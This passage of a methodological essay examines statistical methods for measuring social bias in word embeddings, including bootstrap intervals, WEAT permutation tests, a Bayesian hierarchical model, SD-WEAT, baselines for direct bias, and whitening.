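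Readers can therefore use the interval to reject one ranking and support another, which is the best argument for publishing it. The p-values should be treated with some caution, because Mirzaev and colleagues do not explain how they calculated them. If they compared two separate distributions, resampling both forums together might still show a difference between politics and pictures. This is less of a concern for the programming result, because ignoring a positive covariance makes a test too conservative. However, that result uses fixed vectors for each forum, so it does not account for variation from the random seed or the choice of documents, and word frequency could still explain part of the gap.

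A score with an interval from the term bootstrap still needs its training settings reported, because the number of dimensions changed the score even more than the choice of words did.

### A century of Japanese text

Sakai, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition*, applied the term bootstrap to a much longer series. They trained a separate skip-gram model on Japanese books and magazines for each year of the twentieth century and measured how much closer words about home, work and politics lay to female words than to male words. Their lists contained 85 words for home, 551 for work, 35 for politics and 20 gender pairs. They had removed words that are female by definition, such as *housewife*, from the home list, but putting them back hardly changed the curves. For each year, they redrew the topic words and the gender words 1,000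 times.

Sakai and colleagues report that the 95 per cent intervals are too narrow to see on their charts. This is surprising because their trend for politics falls by only about 0.012 between 1900 and 1944. If the scores of the 35 politics words had a standard deviation of just 0.02, the interval around their average would be about ±0.007, even without resampling the gender words. Perhaps the charts show the uncertainty in the average of the 1,000 resampled scores, which shrinks towards zero with more samples and does not measure how much the score depends on the choice of words. The bootstrap standard error is the standard deviation of the resampled scores, not divided by √1,000.

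Their main finding, that work and politics moved away from women before 1945 and towards them afterwards, may well be right. They scored the same words every year, which should cancel much of the effect of word choice on changes over time. They could check this by repeatedly drawing a set of words, scoring all the years with it, and fitting the trends.

### What the interval means when people choose the words

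Hesterberg's rule is that a bootstrap should draw resamples "the same way the sample was drawn in real life". But researchers don't draw word pairs such as *she–he* at random. They pick words because they are obvious or frequent, or because an earlier paper used them, as in 7 of the 18 papers that Antoniak and Mimno surveyed. Mirzaev and colleagues call the chosen words "a sample of the canonical term set", but they don't define that set, and they argue that nobody can identify it.

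Ethayarajh and colleagues used WEAT to compare *door* with *curtain*. They found that *door* was the more male of the two when the attribute words were *masculine* and *feminine*, but the more female when they were *man* and *woman*. Each list in this test contains a single word, so a bootstrap would draw the same words every time and return an interval of zero width, even though a reasonable change of words reverses the result. Longer lists have the same limitation, because the bootstrap only resamples words already on the list and cannot show how the score would change with words the analyst never considered. If the analyst picked words because they gave a strong effect, the interval will surround an exaggerated score.

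The bootstrap also gives intervals that are too narrow when words are related, because it treats them as independent evidence. Du and colleagues found that the words within a list often rise and fall together, and the ten standard pairs include three forms of the same pronouns (*she–he*, *her–his* and *herself–himself*). For test questions that come in related groups, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that treat each group as a unit. The equivalent here is to draw the three pronoun pairs together or not at all, although this leaves an even smaller sample.

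The interval measures how much the score depends on the particular words on the list. A wide interval shows that a few pairs or occupations are driving the result, which is a good reason to distrust a ranking however the words were chosen. A narrow interval is weaker evidence that the ranking is reliable, because other analysts' lists may differ from this one in ways that the bootstrap cannot reproduce. It is safest to treat the interval as a minimum for the uncertainty from word choice, and to score the corpus with one or two independently compiled lists as well.

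If a claim concerns exactly the occupations in a national census, the neutral words are not a sample, and the analyst can hold that list fixed and redraw only the defining pairs. In other cases the analyst can make the neutral words a random sample, for instance by listing every occupation title that occurs at least 100 times in each corpus and randomly drawing 200 of them. The interval then has its ordinary meaning for that pool of titles. Defining pairs are harder to sample this way because English has only a few dozen common pairs of words that differ mainly in gender. Du and colleagues used 23, more than most studies.

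## Why a small p-value can mislead, and the Bayesian alternative

WEAT's own measure of uncertainty is the p-value from its permutation test. The test compares many groupings of the same words, so it accounts only for chance in how those words are grouped. A small p-value therefore doesn't show that the choice of words hardly matters, though a reader could easily take it that way.

### What the permutation test leaves out

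The test keeps the vectors, the attribute words and the target words fixed, and changes only which target words count as X and which as Y. With eight target words in each list, a p-value of 0.01 means that about 129 of the 12,870 possible splits give a larger difference than the original. That is good evidence that the analyst's grouping, such as mathematics words and arts words, is related to those sixteen words' associations in that set of vectors.

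A small p-value is not evidence about other target words, other attribute words or other training runs. On the test with names, careers and family, for example, Rai and Awekar's word2vec and fastText models showed bias in opposite directions on average. A permutation test on one of the word2vec models would give a tiny p-value without revealing this disagreement. A small p-value also doesn't show that the words' meanings caused the result, because GloVe can separate common words from rare ones by frequency alone.

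Unlike a WEAT p-value, a p-value from the Implicit Association Test reflects how much results vary between people, such as the 32 who took it in the original study of flowers and insects. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues liken a WEAT score to an average over everyone who wrote the corpus, and concede that they have "no way to observe variation between subjects or between trials".

The p-value also depends on the number of words, so a smaller p-value need not mean a stronger bias. Caliskan and colleagues report an effect size of 1.50 both for flowers and insects and for one of their tests with European American and African American names. The p-value is 10⁻⁷ for the flowers test, which has 25 target words in each group, and 10⁻⁴ for the names test, which has 16.

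Large p-values are also hard to interpret because, as Schröder and colleagues point out, the test can confirm a stereotype but cannot rule one out. Large p-values may be rare in practice, though. Chan (2022) warns users of the R package *sweater* that the exact test "is almost always significant". This isn't surprising, because analysts mostly choose word lists they expect to differ.

### The objection to averaging

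Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak object that the test averages the cosines, first over the attribute words and then over each target list. The individual cosines vary widely. For *priest*, the closest attributes were ordinary words about people, and the rest followed no clear pattern. They argue that a test on averages creates "false confidence" because two sets of cosines can have the same averages but very different spreads.

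To demonstrate this, they simulated data with no bias at all. Each of 16 target words, eight a side, received eight random cosines with the words in A and eight with the words in B. All 256 came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.08, which is about the spread they had observed among neutral words. They picked out one unusual sample, with a test statistic of 0.39 and an effect size of 1.27. The permutation test gave it two-sided p-values of 0.011 for the test statistic and 0.0086 for the effect size. (The two should be identical, because every split of the same words has the same overall standard deviation. Rounding may explain the gap.)

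They then drew 10,000 new samples and reported that around 38 per cent had an effect size at least as extreme as 1.27. If that were right, more than a third of unbiased data sets would look strongly biased.

### Why the 38 per cent is wrong

The correct figure is below 1 per cent, and it takes only a short calculation to find it. Each target word's association is the difference between two averages of eight cosines, so its standard deviation is 0.08 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.04. The sixteen associations are then independent draws from one normal distribution, and comparing eight of them with the other eight is a textbook t-test. For two target lists of equal length with N words in total, the effect size d (dividing by n in the standard deviation) converts to a t statistic:

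t = d × √(N − 2) / √(4 − d²)

With d = 1.27 and N = 16, t is 3.08. A t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom produces a value at least that far from zero, in either direction, about 0.8 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation is computed with N − 1 instead, the figure is about 0.6 per cent. The spread of 0.08 cancels out, so a different value would not make the claim correct.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's own results also support the figure of 0.8 per cent. The permutation test had given the chosen sample a p-value of 0.0086, which is very close. Their chart of the simulated effect sizes has an axis that runs to 5, although an effect size from lists of equal length cannot exceed 2. The program must therefore have computed something other than the WEAT effect size. If it had multiplied every effect size by √8, roughly 39 per cent would have exceeded 1.27, so an error involving the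 list length of eight is one possible cause, but this is a guess. The 38 per cent figure appears both in their 2023 preprint and in the version that *Computational Linguistics* published in 2024.

The formula above gives a p-value close to those computed from real vectors. For mathematics and arts, also with eight words on each side, Caliskan and colleagues report an effect size of 1.06 and a one-sided p-value of 0.018. Chan reproduced the test by random resampling and got 0.0171. The formula gives about 0.017.

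The table compares this and three other figures in the paper with the corrected values.

| Figure | Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak | Corrected or recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased samples with an effect size of 1.27 or more, either direction | 38% | 0.8% (or 0.6% with n − 1) |
| Unbiased samples with a test statistic of 0.39 or more, either direction | 1% | 1.5% |
| p-value of a t-test on raw cosines (0.02), relative to the permutation p-value | more than ten times as high | about twice as high |
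| Range of effect sizes in Caliskan and colleagues' tests | 1.81 to 2.06 | 1.06 to 1.81 |

### What remains of the objection

The t-test in the table compared the X words with the Y words on their cosines with A alone. A similar test for B gave a p-value of 0.22, which Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak take as even less reason to see a bias. But WEAT combines the two differences, and testing them separately loses power. The combined difference in the chosen sample is 0.39/8, or 0.049. If we treat all 256 raw cosines as independent, its standard error is 0.08 × √(4/64) = 0.02, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.015. The permutation test on averages gave 0.011, so averaging made almost no difference to the p-value.

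When cosines are not independent, it is safer to use one average per target word, which avoids inflating the rate of false positives. Suppose some target words are close to nearly everything, so that any two cosines of the same word have a correlation of 0.3. Eight cosines of one word then carry as much information as about 2.6 independent ones (8 divided by 1 + 7 × 0.3). A t-test that counts all eight would give a "significant" difference in about 27 per cent of unbiased data sets, instead of 5 per cent.

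The objection is much stronger against the effect size. An effect size of 1.27 describes a difference of only 0.049 between cosines, but it sounds enormous to a reader used to the convention that 0.8 is large. WEAT divides the difference by the standard deviation of averages, which shrinks as the attribute lists get longer. If the two target lists differ in association by 0.03 and the cosines otherwise behave as in the simulation, the effect size will be about 0.7 with eight words in each attribute list and about 1.1 with 25.

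Something like this may have happened in Caliskan and colleagues' tests with names. The same names gave an effect size of 1.50 with 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, and 1.28 with eight of each, though the shorter lists also contained different words. Publishing the raw difference in cosines next to the effect size would let readers compare the two.

### Why scores need control words

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also criticise a simpler metric, the mean average cosine distance (MAC), which Thomas Manzini and colleagues proposed in 2019 for biases that involve more than two groups. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine, so a distance of 1 means that two vectors are at right angles. MAC takes each target word's average distance from each set of stereotypical attributes, then averages over all the words and sets:

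MAC = average over target words t and attribute sets A of [average over a in A of (1 − cos(t, a))]

The religion test has 15 target words, such as *rabbi*, *church* and *quran*, and 11 attribute words from stereotypes of Jews, Christians and Muslims, such as *greedy*, *judgemental* and *violent*. In vectors trained on Reddit, MAC was 0.859, which corresponds to an average cosine similarity of 0.141. Manzini and colleagues treated this as bias and tried to remove it.

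The metric does not distinguish between a stereotype and its opposite. *Greedy* belongs to a stereotype of Jews, but its distance from *quran* counts as much as its distance from *rabbi*. The metric also has no baseline, since Manzini and colleagues never measured how close religious words are to attributes unrelated to the stereotypes.

A version of MAC in Chan's software documentation shows why a baseline matters. The average cosine between 76 occupations and 20 male words in the Google News vectors is 0.138, but *nurse* scores 0.144, while *scientist* scores 0.083 and *manager* 0.047. The score mostly reflects how readily a word appears in text about people. Only a comparison with female words would show whether occupations lean male.

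Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak therefore added two lists of control words. One has more than 220 words they considered neutral, such as *hamburger* and *hydroxide*. The other has 85 words related to human life, such as *breakfast* and *walk*, because words about people may be closer to *christian* or *mother* than *hydroxide* is, even without any stereotype. In the Reddit vectors, about 64 per cent of the cosines between religious words and their own stereotypes were larger than 0.141 in absolute value, but so were 44 per cent of the cosines between religious words and neutral words. So an average of 0.141 is poor evidence of bias by itself.

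The control lists also have weaknesses. The authors picked the words by intuition, and the neutral list includes first names such as *donovan*, as well as *eid*, *parable* and *epistles*, which are hardly neutral in a test about religion. The human list contains *storage* and *annually*. A few odd words make little difference in lists this long, but anyone who reuses the lists should check that they suit the new topic. WEAT needs control words less than MAC does, because it already compares each target word with two opposing attribute lists.

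### The hierarchical model, step by step

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak want to replace both metrics with a Bayesian model of the individual cosine distances. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution for each unknown quantity before the analyst looks at the data. It combines the prior with the data to get a posterior distribution, which shows how plausible each value is given the data.

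The model sorts the attributes of each target word into four groups. For *rabbi*, the associated group contains *greedy* and the other attributes from the stereotype of Jews. The different group contains the attributes from the other two stereotypes, and the remaining groups are the human and neutral control words. Each target word w has its own mean distance to each group:

distance from w to an attribute ~ Normal(mean for w and the attribute's group, σ)

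The means of different words are linked. For the associated group,

mean for w ~ Normal(ā, σₐ)

where ā is the average for all target words and σₐ is how much the words differ from one another. The other three groups have the same structure. The priors for the four overall averages are normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3, so the model starts from the assumption that words are probably unrelated. The priors for the spreads between words are exponential with rate 2, which means an average of 0.5.

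Because the words' means share a distribution, the model pulls uncertain estimates towards the overall average. Suppose the distances between *rabbi* and its four associated attributes have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.15. If the overall average is 0.90 and the words' means have a standard deviation of 0.10 around it, the data for *rabbi* get a weight of 4/0.15² = 178 and the overall average gets 1/0.10² = 100. The estimate for *rabbi* is then (178 × 0.70 + 100 × 0.90)/278, or about 0.77. With 200 attributes instead of four, it would stay very close to 0.70, so the model mainly adjusts extreme averages that are based on few attributes.

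### What the model found

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak applied the model to Google News, GloVe and Reddit vectors. They compared the groups by checking whether their 89 per cent intervals overlapped. Each interval is the narrowest range that contains 89 per cent of the posterior probability.

For religion, target words were not systematically closer to their own stereotypes than to those of other religions in any of the three sets of vectors. The result for race was the same in Google News and GloVe. In Reddit, words for racial groups were closer to the stereotypes than to the control words, but there was again no clear difference between a group's own stereotypes and those of other groups.

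The gender lists used occupations, such as *doctor* and *programmer* for men and *nurse* and *secretary* for women. In Reddit, gender words had an average distance of about 0.6 from both sets of occupations and about 0.9 from the control words. In Google News and GloVe, the two sets of occupations were also at similar distances from the gender words. Both sets were closer than the neutral words, but in GloVe they were no closer than the human words. Gender was the only topic with noticeable differences for individual target words, which appeared in Google News and Reddit.

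The model also gave weak results for two of the original WEAT tests. In the flowers and insects test, associated words were somewhat closer, but barely more so than neutral words. In the mathematics and arts test, the Reddit vectors showed no systematic differences. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak conclude that word lists as short as the usual ones seldom give a strong reason to claim systematic bias.

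They suggest that anyone who insists on a single number should use the difference between the associated and human groups, along with its uncertainty. This would be a poor choice for the Reddit gender lists, where the difference would be about 0.3. That looks like a large bias, even though gender words are about as close to the opposite sex's occupations as to their own. The difference between the associated and different groups is a better measure of stereotyping.

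That difference is closely related to WEAT. When there are two target lists and two attribute lists, all of the same length, the average cosine for associated pairs minus the average for different pairs is exactly half the numerator of the WEAT effect size. For the sample in the simulation, this difference would be 0.024. So the model and WEAT measure the same contrast, but the model keeps it in units of cosine instead of dividing it by a small standard deviation.

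### What debiasing did to individual words

The model is most useful for examining what a debiasing method does. Hard debiasing removes the part of each vector that lies along the directions representing the bias. Judged by MAC, both hard debiasing and a milder version of it worked on the religion lists. Hard debiasing raised MAC from 0.859 to 0.934 (p = 0.0000003), and the milder version raised it to 0.894 (p = 0.007).

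Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak ran the model again on the vectors after hard debiasing. In the religion test, the average distances for all four groups converged near the level the neutral words had before debiasing. Even the human words shifted, although they needed no correction. For *christian* and *jew*, the order of the associated and different groups reversed, while the pattern for *muslim* did not change.

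In the gender test, the associated and different occupations had mostly moved together, and only *hers* changed much. In the race test, the two overall averages ended up level, mainly because *asian* and *asia* had moved much closer to stereotypes of other groups than to their own. Most other words kept their old pattern, so the level averages do not indicate success. MAC cannot show any of this, because a uniform increase in distance raises it just as much as removing a stereotype does.

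### Whether the model gets the uncertainty right

The model allows for a target word that can be unusually close to, or far from, a whole group of attributes, but it makes no similar allowance for attribute words. In the religion data, the 15 target words and 11 attributes give 165 distances. Of these, 55 are associated, but they involve only 11 different attributes. If *dirty* is close to most words, it lowers five associated distances at once, and the model treats them as five separate pieces of evidence.

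Psychologists face the same problem when many people answer the same questions. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a study of human reasoning, describes the usual remedy, crossed random effects, which treat both participants and items as samples from larger populations. Here, that would mean adding a term for each attribute word. Leaving out this term matters most for comparisons with control words. Much of its effect cancels when we compare the associated and different groups, because *dirty* appears in both, with Islamic words in one and with Jewish and Christian words in the other.

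In that comparison, though, the method may overstate the uncertainty. If *hers* is far from all occupations, it widens both groups' intervals but hardly affects the difference between the groups. Checking whether the intervals overlap doesn't account for this, just as it doesn't when two corpora share a word list. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak call the overlap check a "crude approximation". The posterior distribution of the difference would support their conclusions better, and their model could supply it.

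Their check of the model's fit does not settle either problem, because it only shows that the overall spread of distances is about right. In one example, 90 per cent of the observed distances fell within the model's 89 per cent intervals for single distances, which is close to ideal. But if the distances for one attribute rise and fall together, the intervals for the averages will be too narrow, even if the intervals for single distances are accurate.

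The short lists also limit the conclusion. Each religious stereotype has only three or four attributes, so we should expect wide intervals whether or not the vectors are biased. The results show that these lists cannot establish a systematic religious bias in these vectors, but not that there is none. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak recommend longer lists, and argue that a Bayesian analysis can at least show how the uncertainty falls as the lists grow. They contrast this with an approach based on mathematical bounds, which needed more than 11,903 data points on one popular data set.

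Neither the permutation test nor the hierarchical model adjusts for word frequency. *Bias Identification and Attribution in NLP Models With Regression and Effect Sizes* recommends regression for analysing the output of language systems, partly because it can include other variables that might explain a difference. An analyst could likewise add the logarithm of each word's frequency to the hierarchical model of cosines. Frequency strongly affects GloVe scores, so this adjustment might change the results more than the choice between Bayesian and conventional statistics.

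### SD-WEAT, a score made from many splits

*Enhancing Bias Assessment for Complex Term Groups in Language Embedding Models* (Gray, Milanova and Wu, 2024) takes a different approach to the instability of WEAT with a metric called SD-WEAT. The metric pools the two attribute lists, randomly draws two new sets of two words each, and computes the WEAT effect size with these sets. It repeats this process 100 times and reports the standard deviation of the effect sizes. If the attribute words strongly separate the target lists, some draws will give large positive values and others large negative ones, so the standard deviation will be high.

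Gray and colleagues also ran a negative control, drawing attribute words at random from the whole GloVe vocabulary. Their p-value shows whether the real attribute words produce more spread than random ones. The table gives their results for three tests with the same GloVe vectors that Caliskan and colleagues used.

| Test | WEAT | WEAT p-value | SD-WEAT | SD-WEAT p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names, career and family | 1.81 | <0.001 | 1.35 | <0.001 |
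| Science and arts, male and female terms | 1.24 | 0.005 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Mathematics and arts, male and female terms | 1.06 | 0.02 | 0.69 | >0.99 |

On the last two tests, gender words separated the target lists no better than random words from the dictionary. This supports using control words but does not show that the gender association is absent. Mathematics and arts differ in so many ways that many random words will be closer to one than to the other, so gender words need a strong association to do better than the control.

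Across all ten standard tests, SD-WEAT had a correlation of 0.79 with WEAT. Gray and colleagues also trained nine models for each embedding method, using three samples of Wikipedia and three seeds per sample. SD-WEAT scores varied less than WEAT scores across these models, and they take this as a sign of greater reliability. However, SD-WEAT scores also tend to be smaller and closer together than WEAT scores, so lower variation does not by itself make SD-WEAT better at distinguishing biased models from unbiased ones.

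Pooling the attribute words creates a more basic problem, because it discards which words are male and which are female. SD-WEAT would give the same score if women were instead linked with science and men with the arts. With eight male and eight female words in the pool, only about 14 per cent of draws compare two male words with two female ones. Many of the others compare mixed sets, such as *woman* and *boy* with *man* and *daughter*, where age or family may matter as much as gender. Gray and colleagues see pooling as an advantage for categories like age or race, which do not divide neatly in two, but the score then shows only that the attribute words make some difference.

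The spread that SD-WEAT reports is therefore not a margin of error for a WEAT score. Bootstrapping the terms gives a margin of error that reflects the choice of words. The R package *Tools and replication materials for Caliskan, Bryson, and Narayanan (2017)* offers bootstrapped versions of the original statistics with confidence intervals.

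## Whether an absolute bias score can be interpreted

A confidence interval shows how far a score might move, but not whether the score is high or low. The usual example comes from Bolukbasi and colleagues, who reported a direct bias of 0.08 for 327 occupations in the Google News vectors and took it as confirmation of gender bias. Mirzaev and colleagues object that the number cannot support that conclusion.

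The vectors may well be biased even if the 0.08 does not prove it, because Bolukbasi and colleagues also found other evidence. They used the vectors to generate 150 analogies of the form "she is to x as he is to y", and 29 of these were each judged stereotyped by at least half of the crowd-workers who rated them. They also ranked the occupations along the *she–he* direction, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.51 with crowd ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is.

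### The argument against absolute values

Mirzaev and colleagues do not set their case out formally, but it amounts to this:

1. A score shows that an embedding is biased only if we know what an unbiased embedding would score.
2. It shows how biased the embedding is only if we also know how much extra bias a higher score stands for.
3. The formula for direct bias tells us neither.
4. The score also changes with the number of dimensions, often by more than it changes between corpora.
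5. So 0.08 alone does not show that the Google News vectors are biased, or by how much.

The minimum and maximum of direct bias, 0 and 1, are little use as reference points, although someone might cite them to reject the third premise. A score of 1 would require every occupation to point exactly along the gender direction, and a score of 0 would require every occupation to be exactly perpendicular to it. Neither happens when a program learns vectors from real text.

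Even a score of 0 would not rule out bias, because the gender direction combines ten word pairs. If the pairs' difference vectors have equal length and a cosine of 0.5 with one another, as in the earlier calculation, each has a cosine of about 0.74 with the gender direction. A word's vector could be perpendicular to that direction and still have a cosine of up to 0.67 with *she* minus *he*.

WEAT has related problems. Schröder and colleagues test whether a score's possible range stays the same when the attribute words change, and whether a score of zero guarantees the absence of bias. The WEAT effect size has a fixed range for target lists of equal length, but a score of zero does not guarantee the absence of bias, because words from opposite target lists that lean the same way can cancel out. For the association score of a single word, zero does mean no bias, but the range depends on the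 attribute words. With one attribute word on each side, the maximum is √(2 − 2 × the cosine between the two attribute words). This is 0.89 for a cosine of 0.6 and 0.63 for a cosine of 0.8, so an association of 0.3 could be a third of the maximum or nearly half.

Some people conclude from arguments like these that a bias score is meaningless without its training settings. Others conclude that the score is meaningful once the settings are known, and still others that only rankings under fixed settings are meaningful.

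### What the settings add

A direct bias of 0.08 means almost nothing without its settings. It is half of what random directions would give at 25 dimensions, the same as they would give at 100, and nearly twice as much as they would give at 300. An extreme score can still be informative without the exact settings, since a direct bias of 0.5 would be far above chance at any of these sizes.

Knowing the settings doesn't by itself make a score meaningful. Anyone can download the Google News vectors, enter the ten pairs and the 327 occupations, and check that 0.08 was calculated correctly, but they still won't know whether 0.08 is a lot. The settings help indirectly, because a reader can use them to measure something else under the same conditions and compare the results.

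Rankings don't need a scale, which is why Mirzaev and colleagues prefer them. But a ranking can be unreliable even when the settings are fixed. The order of Twitter and Wikipedia depends on the number of dimensions, so two analysts who each keep to a different configuration can reach opposite conclusions. *War* came to score as more female than *hostess* when Valentini and colleagues deleted sentences containing *he*, although the settings had not changed. A ranking also doesn't show how large the bias is, so the least biased of five corpora may still be very biased.

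Some rankings, however, stay similar even when the settings change a lot. Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations along the *she–he* direction in the Google News vectors and in GloVe vectors trained on web pages. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.81, although the algorithm and corpus differed. So the better test of a ranking is whether it holds under several reasonable configurations.

### A baseline from random words

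The simplest way to set a baseline for the 0.08 score is to compute the same score for other words. Bolukbasi and colleagues did something similar to show that their gender direction was real. They compared the principal components of the ten pair differences with those of ten random vectors in 300 dimensions, averaged over 1,000 draws. They did not report a comparison of this kind for the 0.08 score.

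The table lists three possible baselines, all for 300 dimensions. The middle two are rough estimates from figures that other papers report for the Google News vectors.

| What is measured | Average absolute cosine |
|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.046 |
| Ordinary words along the direction of one gender pair | 0.04 to 0.07 |
| Random pairs of words | 0.077 |
| 327 occupations along the gender direction | 0.08 |

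The estimate for ordinary words starts from the standard deviation of 0.053 that Zhang and colleagues found for their cosine differences. Dividing a cosine difference by the length of the pair's difference vector gives the word's cosine with that pair's direction. The length is between 0.63 and 1 if the cosine between the pair's two words is between 0.5 and 0.8. The estimate also assumes that the scores follow a bell curve around zero.

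The estimate for random pairs uses a measurement from *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, by Seitaro Ono, Senna Ross and Jun Saiki. In a sample of 2,000 vectors, they found that the cosines between words had a mean of 0.059 and a standard deviation of 0.074. If those cosines follow a bell curve, their average absolute value is about 0.077.

Ordinary words measured along the gender direction are a better baseline than random pairs, because random words share a common component that largely disappears when we subtract *he* from *she*. Occupations look unremarkable compared with random pairs, but they lean an estimated 1.2 to 2 times as much as ordinary words do. Anyone with the vectors could replace this estimate with an exact figure in minutes by scoring a few thousand words about as frequent as the occupations.

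Subtracting the baseline from the score would give the wrong value for bias. If each word's cosine is the sum of a real lean and independent noise, both normally distributed around zero, the squares of their average sizes add. With random directions as the noise, the real lean in the Google News vectors would average √(0.08² − 0.046²), or about 0.065, whereas subtraction gives 0.034. At 100 dimensions, the same lean would produce a score of √(0.065² + 0.08²), or about 0.10. Dividing by the baseline doesn't work either, because the same lean would give a ratio of 1.7 at 300 dimensions and 1.3 at 100.

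A baseline like this shows whether occupations lean more than other words do. It does not show whether they lean more than they should.

### Checking scores against employment figures

Relating a bias score to outside data can give it a unit. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) compares the gender scores of occupations with women's share of the workers in each one. The score is a word's distance from the average of a list of male words minus its distance from the average of a list of female words, so a positive score means that the occupation is closer to the female words.

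In the Google News vectors, the scores explained 46 per cent of the variation in the log proportion of women in each occupation in 2015. The fitted line passed through the origin, so occupations with equal numbers of women and men scored about zero. Garg and colleagues repeated the analysis with separate vectors for each decade from 1910 to 1990. The relationship was similar in every decade, with a score of −0.05 corresponding to a workforce that was about 12 per cent women.

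This is close to what absolute values lack, according to the argument against them. The log proportion must be the log of the ratio of women to men, since an even split gives zero. On a straight line through the origin, a score of −0.025 would then correspond to about 27 per cent women, and a score of −0.10 to about 2 per cent.

More than half of the variation is unexplained, so the conversion's 12 per cent is an average for occupations with that score and could be far off for any one of them. The line also applies only to one formula and one family of vectors, and vectors with a different number of dimensions would need a new line. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) made a similar check with 62 occupations and official British statistics, and found a correlation of 0.57.

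The scores may reflect stereotypes more than employment. Garg and colleagues also compared them with the crowdsourced stereotype ratings from Bolukbasi and colleagues. For occupations with both ratings and employment data, the ratings explained 66 per cent of the variation in the scores, and employment explained 41 per cent. When both were included in one regression, employment was no longer a significant predictor. Reading −0.05 as "12 per cent women" therefore expresses a measure of stereotypes in units of employment.

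It is also unclear what score would count as unbiased. If a corpus mentioned women and men in each job in proportion to the workforce, vectors trained on it would have a direct bias well above the random baseline, because many jobs are mostly done by one sex. A historian might call such a corpus accurate, while an employer who used the vectors to sort CVs would have good reason to call it biased. Calibration cannot settle which score should count as zero bias, so an author has to choose one and report that choice.

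### Scores based on word counts

A score can also have a unit of its own if the analyst counts words and skips the embedding. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, use the difference between a word's pointwise mutual information with female words and with male words. This simplifies to

bias = log (probability of the word near female words / probability of the word near male words)

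In Wikipedia, *nurse* scored 1.316. Since e^1.316 is about 3.73, a word near a female term is about 3.73 times as likely to be *nurse* as a word near a male term. Readers can understand this ratio without knowing what a typical score is.

For words that are rare in both contexts, the score is close to the logarithm of an odds ratio, which has a standard confidence interval:

bias ± 1.96 × √(1/f + 1/m)

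Here f and m are the numbers of times the word occurs near female and male terms. Suppose the two sets of terms have the same number of neighbours. If f is 373 and m is 100, the ratio is 3.73, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.0 to 4.7. If f is 37 and m is 10, the ratio is almost the same, but the interval runs from 1.8 to 7.4.

The counts also correlate with outside facts roughly as well as embeddings do. For occupations, the correlation with the share of women was 0.69 for counts and 0.71 for both skip-gram and GloVe. For first names that both sexes use, it was 0.78 for counts and 0.75 for both kinds of embedding.

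Bolukbasi and colleagues argued against simple counts because writers mention what is unusual. *Male nurse* is several times as common as *female nurse*, so counting such phrases would make nurses look male. The Wikipedia result suggests that this is mainly a problem with the words *male* and *female*. Valentini and colleagues counted all words within ten words of any term on a longer list, which includes *he*, *she*, *his* and *her*, and *nurse* came out as strongly female.

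Their interval is still probably too narrow, because it treats each occurrence as independent and the list of gendered words as fixed. An article about one nurse may contain the word and *she* many times. When Valentini and colleagues tested skip-gram scores by shuffling the female and male terms, only two occupations had scores significantly different from zero, whereas most were significant in the odds-ratio test. They attributed this to the low power of shuffling short lists. But shuffling tests how much the particular gendered words matter, which the odds ratio does not measure, so the two tests would differ even with longer lists.

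Averaging absolute values over a list of occupations again gives a score above zero even when no word is biased. A word that occurs 25 times on each side has no lean, but noise in counts of that size produces an average absolute score of about 0.23. The analyst can at least calculate this floor from the counts.

### What whitening does

Ono and colleagues keep the cosine and try to repair the space instead. Their target is anisotropy, the crowding of vectors into a few directions. Whitening stretches and squeezes the space until the vectors vary equally in every direction:

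1. Take a large sample of vectors from the model, and compute their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much they vary in each direction.
2. Replace every vector x with Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ). This moves the mean to zero and divides each principal direction by its standard deviation.
3. Run WEAT on the new vectors.

Suppose vectors with a mean of zero have a standard deviation of 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. The vectors (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) have a cosine of 0.88, mostly because both have large values on the first axis, where all the vectors tend to have large values. Whitening turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0. Many transformations equalise the variance like this. Ono and colleagues use zero-phase component analysis (ZCA), the one that moves the vectors least.

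They ran the ten standard WEAT tests on seven models before and after whitening. The models were word2vec, GloVe, the language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained further with SimCSE, a method that spreads vectors apart. To check quality, they compared cosines with people's ratings of word similarity in the WordSim-353 data set.

| Model | Mean cosine, before and after | Correlation with people's ratings, before and after | Tests whose significance changed (of 10) |
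|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.059, 0.013 | 0.69, 0.66 | 3 |
| GloVe | 0.192, 0.040 | 0.48, 0.59 | 1 |
| SimCSE BERT | 0.386, 0.001 | 0.72, 0.73 | 4 |
| SimCSE RoBERTa | 0.475, 0.001 | 0.54, 0.53 | 3 |
| BERT | 0.821, 0.002 | 0.56, 0.66 | 5 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954, 0.001 | 0.45, 0.56 | 1 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997, 0.001 | 0.26, 0.62 | 5 |

Whitening changed the significance of 22 of the 70 results (31 per cent). Twelve lost significance and ten gained it. Some effect sizes changed by a large amount. In GPT-2, weapons were closer than musical instruments to pleasant words before whitening, with an effect size of −0.87. After whitening, the effect size was 1.05, in the expected direction. In GloVe, the effect size for the longest lists of European American and African American names fell from 0.95 to 0.24.

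Counting changes of status exaggerates small shifts across the 5 per cent threshold and misses large shifts that do not cross it. But 29 of the 70 results either changed status or moved by more than 0.5, so the effect is not just an artefact of the threshold.

### Whether whitening makes scores comparable

Whitening has a good theoretical justification. Stretching the word vectors can change their cosines without changing how well a skip-gram model fits the text. If two sets of vectors differ only by such a stretch, whitening both with the same sample of words gives them identical cosines. This removes an arbitrary difference that would remain even with full disclosure of the training settings. Real training runs also differ in other ways, so the match would not be perfect.

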